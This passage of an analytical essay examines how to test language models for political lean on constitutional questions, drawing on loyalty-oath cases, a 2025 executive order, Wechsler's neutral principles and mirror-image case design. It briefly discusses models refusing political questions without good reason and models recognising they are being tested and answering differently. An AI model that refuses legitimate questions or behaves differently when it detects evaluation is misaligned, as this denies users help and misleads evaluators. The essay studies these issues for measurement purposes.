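A week later the Court decided *Schneiderman v. United States* (1943). William Schneiderman came from Russia at about age three, joined a communist youth league at sixteen, and soon afterwards joined the party that became the Communist Party of the United States. He became a citizen in 1927. In 1939 the government sued to cancel his citizenship, claiming he had not met the legal requirement that applicants behave for five years as people "attached to the principles of the Constitution". Schneiderman had never been arrested, and the government produced no statement in which he called for violence.

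The Court ruled for him by five votes to three. Frank Murphy's majority opinion did not decide whether the law tested conduct or belief. Murphy wrote that even if it tested belief, the government needed "clear, unequivocal, and convincing" evidence to take away someone's citizenship and did not have it.

The government first argued that Schneiderman wanted changes too sweeping for anyone attached to the Constitution. Murphy replied that the Constitution provides for its own amendment, with almost no limits on what may change. The party's 1928 platform proposed to abolish the Senate, the Supreme Court and the president's veto, and Murphy thought a person could seek all of this peacefully and still be attached to the Constitution. He thought the same of communists who wanted to take private property, perhaps without compensation. The country had done something similar when it freed the slaves,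 and nobody would say that Lincoln was not attached to the Constitution.

The second argument was that the party believed in overthrowing the government by force. Murphy distinguished urging people to violence now from holding a theory that force might someday be justified. The party's writings could support either reading, and he refused to attribute the worse one to a member who had done nothing to show he shared it.

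Chief Justice Harlan Stone's dissent lists what he took to be the Constitution's principles, including protection of civil rights, life, liberty and property; representative government; and change through orderly procedures instead of force or fraud. He thought these principles were incompatible with dictatorship and minority rule. Few liberals or conservatives would reject anything on the list, but it didn't settle the case. Stone thought that years of organising classes and distributing party literature showed a lack of attachment to the Constitution, while the majority thought they didn't show it clearly enough. A test of models built on such a list would have the same problem, because people who agree on "representative government" can still disagree about whether a particular answer conflicts with it.

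*Schneiderman* is weaker authority than *Barnette* because it interprets an act of Congress. The majority assumed that Congress could set whatever conditions it liked for new citizens, and Douglas, concurring, thought it could have excluded communists by name. But he worried that a vague standard would let the government retry people's political faith years later, once their views had become unpopular. Wiley Rutledge added that the best course for a naturalised citizen under such a threat would be "silence or hypocrisy".

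### Who may judge whether an oath is sincere

The Constitution requires state legislators to swear to support it, and the same sentence bans religious tests for public office. In 1965, voters in a mostly Black district elected Julian Bond to the Georgia House of Representatives by 2,320 votes to 487. The following January, days before he was due to take his seat, Bond endorsed a statement by the civil rights organisation he worked for. The statement accused the United States of aggression in Vietnam and expressed sympathy for men unwilling to answer the draft.

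Seventy-five members of the House filed petitions against Bond, arguing that nobody with such views could honestly take the oath. Bond was willing to take it. He told a committee that he admired the courage of people who burned their draft cards but had never urged anyone to do it. He said his own card was in his pocket. The House voted 184 to 12 to exclude him. A lower federal court upheld the exclusion, finding a rational basis for concluding that he could not take the oath in good faith.

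The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Bond v. Floyd* (1966). Earl Warren wrote that a state may require the oath, but that a majority of legislators may not test how sincerely a colleague swears it, because they could use that power to suppress colleagues' dissent "under the guise of judging their loyalty to the Constitution". Georgia also claimed the right to hold legislators to a stricter standard of loyalty than private citizens. Warren rejected this because voters need to know what their representatives think. He left open whether the same protection applies to a legislator who recites the oath as a formality while openly rejecting it.

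Warren was as concerned with the people judging Bond as with Bond himself. His opinion cites James Madison's warning in 1787 that a stronger faction could invent qualifications for office to keep out members of a weaker one.

### Why a general oath is acceptable

In 1968, Boston State Hospital dismissed a research sociologist named Richardson because she would not take the oath that Massachusetts required of public employees. Employees had to promise to "uphold and defend" the federal and state constitutions and to "oppose the overthrow" of either government by force, violence or any illegal or unconstitutional method.

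The Court upheld the oath by four votes to three in *Cole v. Richardson* (1972). Chief Justice Warren Burger first set out what governments may not demand as a condition of employment:

- an oath about political beliefs
- a promise not to criticise the government, or a denial of having done so
- a denial of membership in a group, unless the person knew of its illegal purpose and shared it
- an oath so vague that people have to guess what it means.

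Burger thought the Massachusetts oath avoided these problems because it was only a commitment to live by the country's constitutional processes. He read the promise to "oppose" an overthrow as adding nothing to the oath's first part and requiring no particular action. Massachusetts had not prosecuted anyone under the law since passing it in 1948.

Douglas dissented because the First Amendment protects the right to advocate fundamental changes that people might call an "overthrow", and the oath made Richardson promise to oppose them. Thurgood Marshall, joined by William Brennan, accepted the first part of the oath but found the second too vague. The state's lawyers had argued that employees who swore to it took on a greater duty than other people, which might include using physical force. Marshall considered the traditional oath of support constitutional because it demanded so little.

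Knowing that someone has taken an oath that passes this test therefore tells us almost nothing about how they interpret the Constitution. For example, the majority and the dissenters in *Dobbs* could take it with equal honesty.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The federal government now sets a political standard for language models, but only for those it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only models that developers have built according to two principles.

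**Truth-seeking** means that a model answers factual and analytical questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

**Ideological neutrality** means a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

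That last exception makes the rule partly a disclosure requirement. The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, 120 days to write guidance for agencies. The guidance had to let vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Where practicable, it was to avoid requiring them to reveal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It also had to allow for technical limitations, leave vendors room to comply in different ways, and make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate.

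New contracts must require vendors to comply with both principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor violated them and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor pays for removing the model.

The order sets no numerical standard for neutrality and no baseline for measuring it. Its rule for developers covers bias they introduce "intentionally." Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary training data can shift a model's political positions without anyone intending it, and such a shift would not clearly break the rule. A small bias written into a system prompt might break it, unless the developer disclosed the prompt.

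The order does not mention constitutional interpretation, but its subject matter includes some contested constitutional questions. Suppose a federal employee asks a model whether universities may consider an applicant's race. The truth-seeking principle favours an accurate report of the Court's 2023 decision against Harvard. How the order applies is much less clear if the employee asks whether that decision was correct. A model that sided with the dissenting justices might appear to promote DEI, while one that sided with the majority might look partisan to a different administration. A request for the best argument on each side should be safe, because the user has asked for those judgements.

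The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) defends the order as protecting Americans from answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Some of the order's examples support that concern, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Those changes are factual errors whatever one thinks of diversity programmes. Supporters can point out that the order says the government should be hesitant to regulate private AI products, and that any buyer may specify what it wants.

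The order's definition is weak because DEI is the only ideology it names, and its description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", whose existence and extent are partly matters of evidence. A model that summarised that evidence fairly could satisfy the first principle and still look suspect under the second. The general wording also covers conservative dogmas, but the order gives agencies only one example. Jackson's point about creeds applies here because a later president could keep both principles and name a different dogma.

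### What carries over from people to models

The four cases separate several things that a test might look for, and the reasons for allowing or forbidding each one change when the subject is a model:

| What the test looks for | In a person | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the law | States may require pupils to study it | Useful where the law is settled |
| A promise of support | Allowed if it is general | Very weak evidence |
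| Lawful conduct | Allowed | Probably the best evidence |
| Sincerity | Legislators may not judge a colleague's | No clear legal barrier, but hard to measure |
| Political opinion | Mostly off limits | The model has no settled right, but developers and users have interests |

Of the tests for people, the Court most readily accepts a promise to support the Constitution, but this test is the least informative for models. Someone who swears an oath falsely risks a perjury charge and a damaged reputation. A developer can train a model to make the same promise in every conversation, which would show only that the training had worked. Black and Douglas's remark about coerced words applies even more strongly to models.

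*Schneiderman* offers a better starting point, because the line between peaceful change and force can be made into a test of conduct. An examiner could ask a model to draft a constitutional amendment abolishing the Senate, then ask it to plan how armed men could shut the Senate down. A model that helps with the first request and refuses the second respects constitutional processes, and the examiner can mark both answers without deciding whether the Senate should exist. This test works less well when officials disagree about what is lawful, as they did over the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies.

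The rule against probing sincerity applies only partly to models, because it protected Bond's freedom to dissent and no court has established that a model has a conscience to protect. An examiner may therefore question a model thousands of times, vary the wording and compare its answers with its conduct, which would be oppressive if done to a legislator. The burden of proof can also change. The government had to meet a high standard against Schneiderman because he stood to lose his citizenship, but a buyer can reasonably ask a vendor to show that its product works as promised. Madison's warning about factions still applies, since a political majority could use a model's "disloyalty" to exclude a competitor's product, as Georgia's legislators used Bond's to exclude him.

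Developers have a stronger claim to protection than their models do. Deciding how a model should discuss abortion is somewhat like editing, and the Court protected political speech by corporations in *Citizens United*. A law ordering every developer to train its models to endorse an official reading of the Constitution would face a serious objection under *Barnette*. An agency choosing a chatbot for its own staff has a stronger legal position, since it is buying a tool and not forcing anyone to speak. But the Court confirmed in *Cole* that governments may not make public jobs depend on political beliefs, and a vendor could argue that public contracts deserve similar treatment, though none of the four cases decides that question.

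Users may have the most at stake. Jackson wrote that "authority here is to be controlled by public opinion, not public opinion by authority". The 2025 order covers only what agencies buy, but a developer may find it cheaper to sell everyone the same model, and a federal definition of neutrality would then also affect the answers the public gets. The government could then influence what people read about the Constitution without compelling anyone to say anything. A developer with strong political views could do the same without government involvement, which is a good reason to test models for lean and publish how the test works.

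## Can mirror-image cases separate principle from preference for an outcome?

An examiner can test a model for lean by swapping the parties' political identities and checking whether the ruling changes. This doesn't require deciding which side should win. The idea comes from constitutional scholarship. Herbert Wechsler (1959), in *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law*, argued that a judge's reason for helping one party must still hold when it would help that party's opponents.

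### Neutral principles

Wechsler, a law professor at Columbia, criticised people who judge a ruling by who won. He argued that someone who approves of a decision only because it favoured a labour union has to accept that a person with different sympathies may just as properly condemn it, and that courts that decide cases this way are only exercising power. He wanted judges to rest rulings on grounds of "adequate neutrality and generality" and to test those grounds on other cases, preferably ones "involving an opposing interest".

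Politicians often fail to apply the same constitutional principle in mirror-image cases. New England challenged a federal trade embargo on constitutional grounds, and the South later used the same argument against the protective tariff that New England wanted. Wechsler also asked how many critics of congressional investigations into suspected communists had objected when Congress investigated the union leader Jimmy Hoffa.

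His demand can be tested without knowing which rulings are correct, because the test compares two rulings with each other. Suppose a model lets a public university refuse a room to a pro-life group because the university expects disorder. If the model then protects a pro-choice group on the same facts, its stated reason can't explain both rulings, so either the groups' politics or random variation made the difference. An originalist and a living constitutionalist could both pass even if they disagreed about every case, because each only has to rule the same way on both cases in a pair.

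The examiner still has to judge whether the two cases are legally alike, and lawyers sometimes disagree about that as much as about the cases themselves.

### What people do when the cause changes

In *'They Saw a Protest'* (2011), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed all participants the same video of a demonstration and had them act as jurors in the protesters' lawsuit against the police. The police had broken up the demonstration and claimed that the protesters were threatening onlookers and blocking access to a building. Half the participants believed that the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed that they were outside a military recruitment centre, opposing the "don't ask, don't tell" policy, which barred openly gay people from serving.

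The researchers grouped participants by their values. Hierarchical communitarians favour traditional social roles and put collective interests ahead of individual ones, while egalitarian individualists reject fixed ranks and favour personal choice. These are the shares of each group who saw the protesters blocking pedestrians:

| Participants | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
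|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarians | 39% | 74% |
| Egalitarian individualists | 76% | 45% |

The participants disagreed about what had happened as well as what the law should be. Someone can sincerely believe that police may stop protesters who block a door, yet see blocking mainly when they dislike the protesters' cause. A model could do the same, citing the same rule in both versions of a case but finding different facts. A test therefore has to compare the factual findings and the ruling as well as the stated rule.

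Legal training may protect people from this. For *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave two invented cases to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each case depended on an ambiguous statute and came in two versions that differed politically but, in the researchers' view, not legally.

In one case, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve near the Mexican border, and participants had to decide whether this counted as depositing "junk" or "debris". The defendants were either aid workers who left the water for people crossing the border illegally or construction workers who left it for themselves while building a border fence.

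In the other case, a police officer had warned a family planning centre that a job applicant belonged to a group on the opposite side of the abortion debate. Depending on the version, the centre either provided information about abortion services or counselled women against abortion. The officer knew that the applicant's membership was confidential but did not know that a law prohibited disclosing it, and participants had to decide whether that ignorance was a defence.

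The public's answers varied with their values, as did the law students' to a only slightly lesser degree, but the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. Some of the public's differences were small. Kahan and colleagues report that 52% of egalitarian individualists and 53% of hierarchical communitarians found a violation when the officer had helped the pro-choice centre. The two groups diverged when the officer had helped the pro-life centre, with 60% of egalitarian individualists finding a violation.

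The same judges were divided along cultural lines about the risks of climate change and legal marijuana, but their political opinions evidently did not make them apply these statutes unevenly. A model could also have political opinions without applying the law unevenly.

But the judges were working on familiar statutory problems. Contested constitutional questions leave more room for judgement, and legal training may offer less protection there. The water case is also an imperfect mirror image, because the construction workers would return to use their own containers, and a lawyer might think this affects whether they had discarded them.

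Supreme Court justices' votes in free-speech cases suggest more partiality. In *Do Justices Defend the Speech They Hate?* (2018), Epstein, Parker and Segal analysed 4,644 votes by 33 justices in 530 cases from the 1953 to 2014 terms. They recorded whether each vote supported the free-speech claim and whether the speech was liberal or conservative. Their statistical model then estimated how likely justices at each end of the political range were to support the claim:

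| Justices | Liberal speech | Conservative speech |
|---|---|---|
| Most liberal | 92% | 52% |
| Most conservative | 12% | 45% |

These figures are for challenges to liberal laws, such as limits on anti-abortion protests. The estimates for conservative laws, such as bans on flag burning, are within five points. A justice's ideology made little difference when the speech was conservative and a very large difference when it was liberal.

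However, these were real cases, not mirror images. The liberal speech included anti-war protests and association with communist groups, while the conservative speech included advertising. A judge can have a legal reason to protect a protest more strongly than an advertisement. Epstein and colleagues controlled for features such as whether the speech was written and whether the law was federal, but these controls can't make different disputes equivalent.

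The political labels are also open to dispute. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), which concerned a prisoner's association with a white supremacist group, the researchers coded the speech as conservative because of its message. The law professor Todd Pettys objected that it should be liberal because the speaker was a prisoner. When the researchers recoded the cases by speaker, the results were similar. Even so, it is hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from the justices' sympathies and how much from differences between the cases. Invented pairs avoid this problem because the researcher controls every fact.

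### Building a pair

A dispute over a room at a public university works well as an example. The university is part of the government, and the First Amendment generally forbids the government to restrict speech because of the views it expresses. The facts have to allow for disagreement. If the university admitted that it had refused each group because of its views, almost any model would rule for both groups.

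1. **Write the dispute without any politics.** A public university lets student groups book rooms, but its rules allow it to refuse a booking if it expects serious disruption. A group books a room for an outside speaker. Its last event drew about 60 protesters, and campus police removed three of them. The university refuses the booking, and the group sues under the First Amendment.
2. **Add the two causes.** In one version the Campus Alliance for Life has invited a speaker against abortion, and the earlier protesters supported abortion rights. In the other, the Campus Alliance for Choice has invited a speaker in favour of abortion rights, and the earlier protesters opposed abortion.
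3. **Add a version with little political content.** The group might want the university to move its term dates. If the model protects this group and the pro-choice group but not the pro-life group, it is probably treating the pro-life group worse than normal, and not just treating the pro-choice group better.
4. **Have lawyers from both sides check the pair.** They should agree that nothing in the law justifies different rulings, even if they disagree about what the ruling should be.
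5. **Ask for a ruling on each version in a separate conversation.** The prompt should be identical, and the researcher should repeat it several times.

The following should stay the same or change between versions:

| Must stay fixed | May change |
|---|---|
| The university's rule and its reason for refusing | The group's cause |
| The number and behaviour of the protesters | The protesters' cause |
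| The group's size, record and legal claim | The one word in its name that identifies the cause |
| The date, the court and the stage of the case | The speaker's position on abortion |
| The order of the parties, arguments and answer options | |
| Length, tone and level of detail | |

The two versions should call each side by the name it uses for itself. If one version says "pro-choice" and the other says "anti-abortion", the wording already favors one side.

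The order of the parties has to stay fixed across mirror-image cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges and found that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the result in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. If the pro-life group came first in one version and the pro-choice group came second in the other, a researcher could easily mistake an effect of order for politics. *Not ready for the bench* reports that changing the format of a question can lead a model to a very different interpretation, so the format has to stay fixed too.

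Separate conversations are necessary because a model given both versions can detect the comparison and make its answers match. People can do the same, so Kahan and colleagues gave each participant only one version. Their experiments could therefore show that a group was inconsistent, but not which individuals were. A model can answer each version without access to the other if any memory feature is off, so researchers can measure inconsistency in a single model.

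The method extends well beyond free speech. Presidential power is especially suitable, because both parties win the presidency and tend to change their minds about its limits. In one version, a Democratic president might withhold money that Congress approved for a border wall, and in the other, a Republican president might withhold money that it approved for wind farms. Cases about searches, rules for demonstrations and the right to sue can also make good pairs. The scope of gun rights or abortion rights has no obvious mirror image, because a case with the political sides switched would involve a different right.

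### Scoring the pairs

There are four possible results for each pair:

| | Pro-choice group wins | Pro-choice group loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Pro-life group wins** | Same ruling | Favours the conservative party |
| **Pro-life group loses** | Favours the liberal party | Same ruling |

Suppose a model decides 100 pairs and gives the same ruling in 80 of them. In the other 20, it favours the liberal party 16 times and the conservative party 4 times. Then

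inconsistency = (16 + 4) / 100 = 20%

net lean = (16 − 4) / 100 = 12 percentage points in the liberal direction

A sign test checks whether chance could explain the uneven split. It ignores the 80 matching pairs, which carry no information about direction. If the model had no lean, each of the other 20 would be as likely to favour one side as the other, like the toss of a coin. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences of 20 tosses. The number with at least 16 heads is

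4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 6,196

The five terms count the sequences with 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 heads. The probability is 6,196 / 1,048,576, or about 0.006. A split this uneven could have occurred in either direction, so the two-sided test doubles the figure to about 0.012. By the usual standard of 0.05, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the lean is uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 4 to 20 points.

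Other results show why a report should include both measures:

| Pairs | Favoured liberal party | Favoured conservative party | Inconsistency | Net lean | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 4 | 20% | 12 points | 0.012 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 0 points | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 6% | 6 points | 0.031 |
| 50 | 8 | 2 | 20% | 12 points | 0.11 |

The model with ten errors in each direction is unreliable but has no overall lean. The model with six errors is far more consistent, but all six favour liberals. With only 50 pairs, a 12-point lean is not statistically significant.

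Random variation alone can produce a lot of inconsistency. If a model rules for the group 90% of the time in both versions, and its rulings vary independently, they will differ in

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

of pairs, almost as many as in the main example, though the model pays no attention to politics. Asking five times and using the majority ruling would reduce that figure to under 2%. A researcher can also run the same version twice and see how often the model disagrees with itself. Noise of this kind should favour each side about equally, so it inflates inconsistency much more than net lean.

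The difficulty of the pairs also affects the score. If 60 of the 100 pairs were so easy that any model would rule the same way twice, all the lean would come from the other 40, where it would be 12 / 40, or 30 points. Net lean is therefore useful for comparing models on the same pairs but has no fixed meaning across tests. The sign test assumes that the pairs are independent. A hundred pairs that only reword the same room dispute provide much less evidence than a hundred different disputes.

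Researchers can get more information from each dispute by varying a fact by degrees. They could raise the number of protesters at the last event from 10 to 200 and record the number at which the model first allows the university to refuse. If that number is 40 for the pro-life group and 80 for the pro-choice group, the model is applying a stricter standard to refusing the pro-choice group. A single pair set at 20 or 150 protesters would miss this difference.

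Mirroring also removes some of the problems with real cases. For example, a model may tend to side with whoever challenges the government, which might explain Bignotti and Camassa's Italian results. That tendency would affect both versions of a mirrored case equally, so it would cancel out when the answers are compared.

### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to have given language models mirrored constitutional cases and counted which political side the differences in their answers favoured. Aldahoul and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used real Supreme Court cases without swapping the parties' politics.

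Some existing studies use designs similar to mirror-image cases. *AFL-Law* checks whether models' verdicts in 100 Indian Supreme Court cases stay the same after legally irrelevant changes, such as persuasive framing or translation into another language. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) varies one detail at a time across 177,100 descriptions of Chinese cases, including whether the presiding judge belongs to the Communist Party. Posner and Saran varied how sympathetic a defendant was. All of these designs could also be used to swap liberal and conservative parties.

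AI developers have used opposing prompts to test political answers more generally. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It used 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 American political topics in nine kinds of task. One request in a pair might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a policy, and the other for an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two responses were similarly helpful:

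| Model | Pairs graded even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic also measured how often models mentioned opposing views and how often they refused to answer. Among the four highest scorers, mentions of opposing views ranged from 46% for Opus 4.1 to 31% for Llama 4. Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing views from 28% to 35%. Newer models have since replaced all six.

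The main score doesn't show which side a model favoured. In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a grader decides whether the first response is better, the second is better or the two are similar, and the score is the share of pairs it calls similar. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, so the grader preferred one response in about 81 pairs. The score would be the same whether those preferences were split evenly between the two sides, for no net lean, or all went to one side, for a lean of six points. The grader's choices show the direction, so anyone who reruns the public test could report it.

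A model also graded the answers, and its standards affected the results. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs, more than the 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.55. The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer was vague or one side's case was noticeably more persuasive, while Sonnet 4.5 marked them down.

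Graders that agree closely are not necessarily neutral. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three models from different companies graded a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a balanced one, with positive scores for the left. They agreed well with one another, but gave the balanced answer an average of +15.5 instead of zero. That was only one answer, and it may not have been perfectly balanced. A mirrored court case avoids grader bias if the model has to end with a ruling for one party, because a simple program can then count the rulings.

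Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Fortune (2025) reported that the company published the test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The results are easier to trust because Anthropic's own models did not come first and the company released its prompts and data. But it ran its own models with instructions to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without them, and it found that such instructions can noticeably affect the score.

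A month earlier, OpenAI had published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), a test of its own models with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. The grading covered five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

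The worst average bias scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed signs of political bias, though that figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. Across its models, charged liberal prompts increased bias more than charged conservative ones did.

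That difference may simply reflect more provocative liberal prompts, because the two sets are not mirror images. On immigration, the charged liberal question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization" while children die, and the conservative one asks why the military isn't making the border safer. The questions differ in their facts, their accusations and what they ask for.

Both companies tested how models discuss politics, not how they decide cases. A model could write equally good briefs for the pro-life and pro-choice groups and still give the room to only one of them, or it could rule the same way for both but write a better brief for the side whose arguments appeared more often in its training data.

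### When different rulings are justified

Sometimes the law treats two apparently similar parties differently for a good reason. If the pro-life group in the room dispute were religious and the pro-choice group were not, the pro-life group could also claim that the university had restricted its free exercise of religion. A model that ruled only for the pro-life group might then be applying the law correctly. Making both groups secular, or both religious, would remove this legal difference between them.

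Wechsler gives an example of a false inconsistency. Justice Benjamin Curtis dissented in *Dred Scott*, arguing that Congress could ban slavery in the territories. In 1862 he argued that President Lincoln had no authority to free slaves in the rebellious states. The two positions appear as contradictory in the records of Curtis's Harvard class. But Curtis could consistently believe that Congress had power over the territories and that the president lacked power over property within the states. An examiner who looked only at whether each opinion helped enslaved people would have recorded a change of side, because the two cases differed in the branch of government and the place as well as the beneficiary.

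Affirmative action is harder, because lawyers disagree about whether the cases are alike. In one version, a university gives an advantage to Black applicants, and in the other, to white applicants. Someone who thinks the Constitution forbids all racial classifications will expect the same ruling in both, while someone who thinks it mainly forbids the subordination of a racial group will expect different rulings, given the history of discrimination against Black Americans. Calling the two cases a mirror-image pair takes a side in that disagreement. Such pairs should stay out of the score, as *LLMs on Trial* leaves out cases in which the law makes the changed detail relevant.

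If a test keeps only the pairs that lawyers from both sides approve, those pairs will tend to come from less divided areas of law. A low lean score on them may not hold for the questions that people argue about most.

### When matching rulings are not enough

A model may recognise that it is taking a political test. Abortion is an obvious sign, and developers train models to be careful with it. Anthropic, for example, has trained for answers that wouldn't identify the model as liberal or conservative. A model might therefore treat pro-life and pro-choice groups alike but favour one side when the political clues are subtler, as with a landlords' association and a tenants' union. Researchers could include both kinds of pair and compare the results. They should also keep some pairs unpublished, because later models may be trained on any that appear online.

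A model's recall of a famous case can also skew the comparison if only one version in the pair resembles that case, such as one of the Supreme Court's cases on protests outside abortion clinics.

Consistent rulings can also be wrong. A model that let the university refuse every group would score zero for both inconsistency and lean, even if the university openly said that it disliked the groups' opinions. So would a model that always ruled for the group, even if the group had planned a riot. A few undisputed cases with known answers would reveal both errors.

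Finally, a rule can burden one side more even when a model applies it evenly. Suppose a city bans all demonstrations within 100 feet of a medical clinic. A model that upholds the ban against both a pro-life protester and a pro-choice protester would pass the test, but the ruling would mostly restrict pro-life groups, because they protest outside clinics far more often. Whether that makes the ban unconstitutional is also contested, and can't be settled by swapping the protesters.

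Critics have made a similar objection to Wechsler's own use of neutral principles. He doubted that the Court had found a neutral basis for *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in public schools. He treated the dispute as a conflict between people who wanted to associate with another race and people who did not, which makes the two sides look equivalent even though segregation existed to keep Black Americans subordinate. The essay *Neutral Principles in the 1950's* argues that Wechsler came to believe defending freedom also meant defending the legality of racial domination because intellectuals of the time sharply separated controversial values from a supposedly uncontroversial framework for arguing about them.

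The same thing can happen when someone writes a pair, because the writer chooses which facts count as the framework and which count as the parties' politics. A model can treat both versions identically without examining that choice. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that full neutrality is impossible in both theory and practice, but that developers can approximate it. Mirrored cases fit that more modest aim because they can catch a model that changes its ruling for political reasons, but they can't establish that the rule it applies is fair.

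## How can a test detect lean without building in its own?

A mirror-image pair can't show how a model answers questions about a right that mainly one side claims, such as a right to abortion. For those questions, an examiner has to ask for an answer directly, which means choosing the questions, the wording, the answer key and the markers. Any of these choices can favour one side. No design removes this problem completely, but several reduce it, though they give up some coverage or precision or take more effort.

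### Choosing the questions

The examiner should sort the questions by a rule published before any model takes the test. One workable rule relies on the justices' votes:

- **Settled:** the justices agreed unanimously on the constitutional point, and no later majority has narrowed or criticised the holding.
- **Contested:** at least two justices dissented on the constitutional point, or the Court has since agreed to reconsider the holding.
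- **Open:** the Court has not decided the question.

Anything that fits none of these descriptions stays out of the test. A unanimous ruling alone doesn't make a question settled, because the Court can weaken the ruling long before overruling it, as it did with *Humphrey's Executor*. The rule also has to apply to each legal point separately, since a majority can agree on the result and split on the legal rule, as in *Dobbs*.

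This rule stops an examiner from calling a question settled just because the examiner's own side won it. But it treats as contested some old rulings that hardly anyone now disputes, such as *Barnette*, which the justices decided six to three. Its results also depend on who sits on the Court. If all nine justices shared one outlook, many live disputes would look settled.

Contested questions should then include equal numbers of liberal and conservative rulings. In the earlier formula for a model that ignores the law, setting K to 0.5 gives an expected score of 50% whatever the model's politics, so a model can no longer raise its score by always favoring one side.

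But balancing the rulings evenly is also a choice, and it can change which way a model appears to lean. Suppose there are 70 conservative rulings and 30 liberal ones. A balanced test keeps all the liberal rulings and drops 40 of the conservative ones, preferably at random. A model that gives conservative answers 60% of the time on both sets is 10 points more liberal than the Court on the full set and 10 points more conservative on the balanced one. The full set is better for measuring how far a model departs from the present Court, while the balanced set is better for comparing models, because a model can't raise its score by guessing the side that usually wins.

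Balancing also relies on somebody's labels. Harvey and Woodruff's *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database* (2013), the published version of the study that Good Authority described, found that the direction labels make judges' preferences appear to affect outcomes more than they do. Pettys's *Free Expression, In-Group Bias, and the Court’s Conservatives* found coding errors and doubtful labels in Epstein and colleagues' free-speech study. Pettys suspects that many of them come partly from the same database.

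An examiner can reduce this problem by having a liberal lawyer and a conservative lawyer independently label both answers to each question, without regard to which one the Court chose. If their labels differ, as they might for presidential immunity, the question can't count towards the balance.

### Same accuracy, opposite leans

The examiner should put each contested question to the model in two separate conversations, asking in one what the courts now hold and in the other how the case ought to come out. An ordinary accuracy score suits the answers about current law. There is no agreed answer key for how a case ought to come out, so the examiner should compare those answers with several keys and report the direction of the differences.

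Suppose a test has 100 contested questions, and the Court's rulings are conservative on 50 and liberal on 50. Asked to decide the cases, models A and B each match the Court 80 times. When A departs from the Court, it gives the liberal answer 16 times and the conservative answer 4 times. B does the reverse. Their accuracy is identical, but A has given 50 − 16 + 4 = 38 conservative answers and B has given 50 − 4 + 16 = 62. The signed result is

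lean = model's conservative share − key's conservative share

In the table below, two invented panels of scholars supply two more keys:

| Key | Conservative answers in the key | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Court's rulings | 50 | 12 points liberal | 12 points conservative |
| The dissents | 50 | 12 points liberal | 12 points conservative |
| Panel of originalists | 65 | 27 points liberal | 3 points liberal |
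| Panel of living constitutionalists | 35 | 3 points conservative | 27 points conservative |

If the examiner uses the dissents instead of the rulings as the answer key, both models' accuracy drops from 80% to 20%, but their leans don't change, because the test is balanced. The gap between the two models' leans is 24 points under every key, so the test can show that A is more liberal than B on these questions without anyone agreeing on which answers are neutral.

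Zheng and colleagues included "Unknown/Hard to Say" among the possible answers about a judge's philosophy. A panel writing a key based on a method should have the same option, even though the key would then cover fewer questions. They also point out that legal philosophy and political ideology are hard to separate. A panel of originalists will probably contain many conservatives, so the gap between a model's answers and the panel's reflects politics as well as method.

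### Forced choices, free text and hedging

A forced choice between two sides is easy to score, but it hides indifference. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers asked 24 models about their preferences and allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. The models chose one of those two between 48% and 100% of the time, and a forced choice would have recorded all of those answers as preferences.

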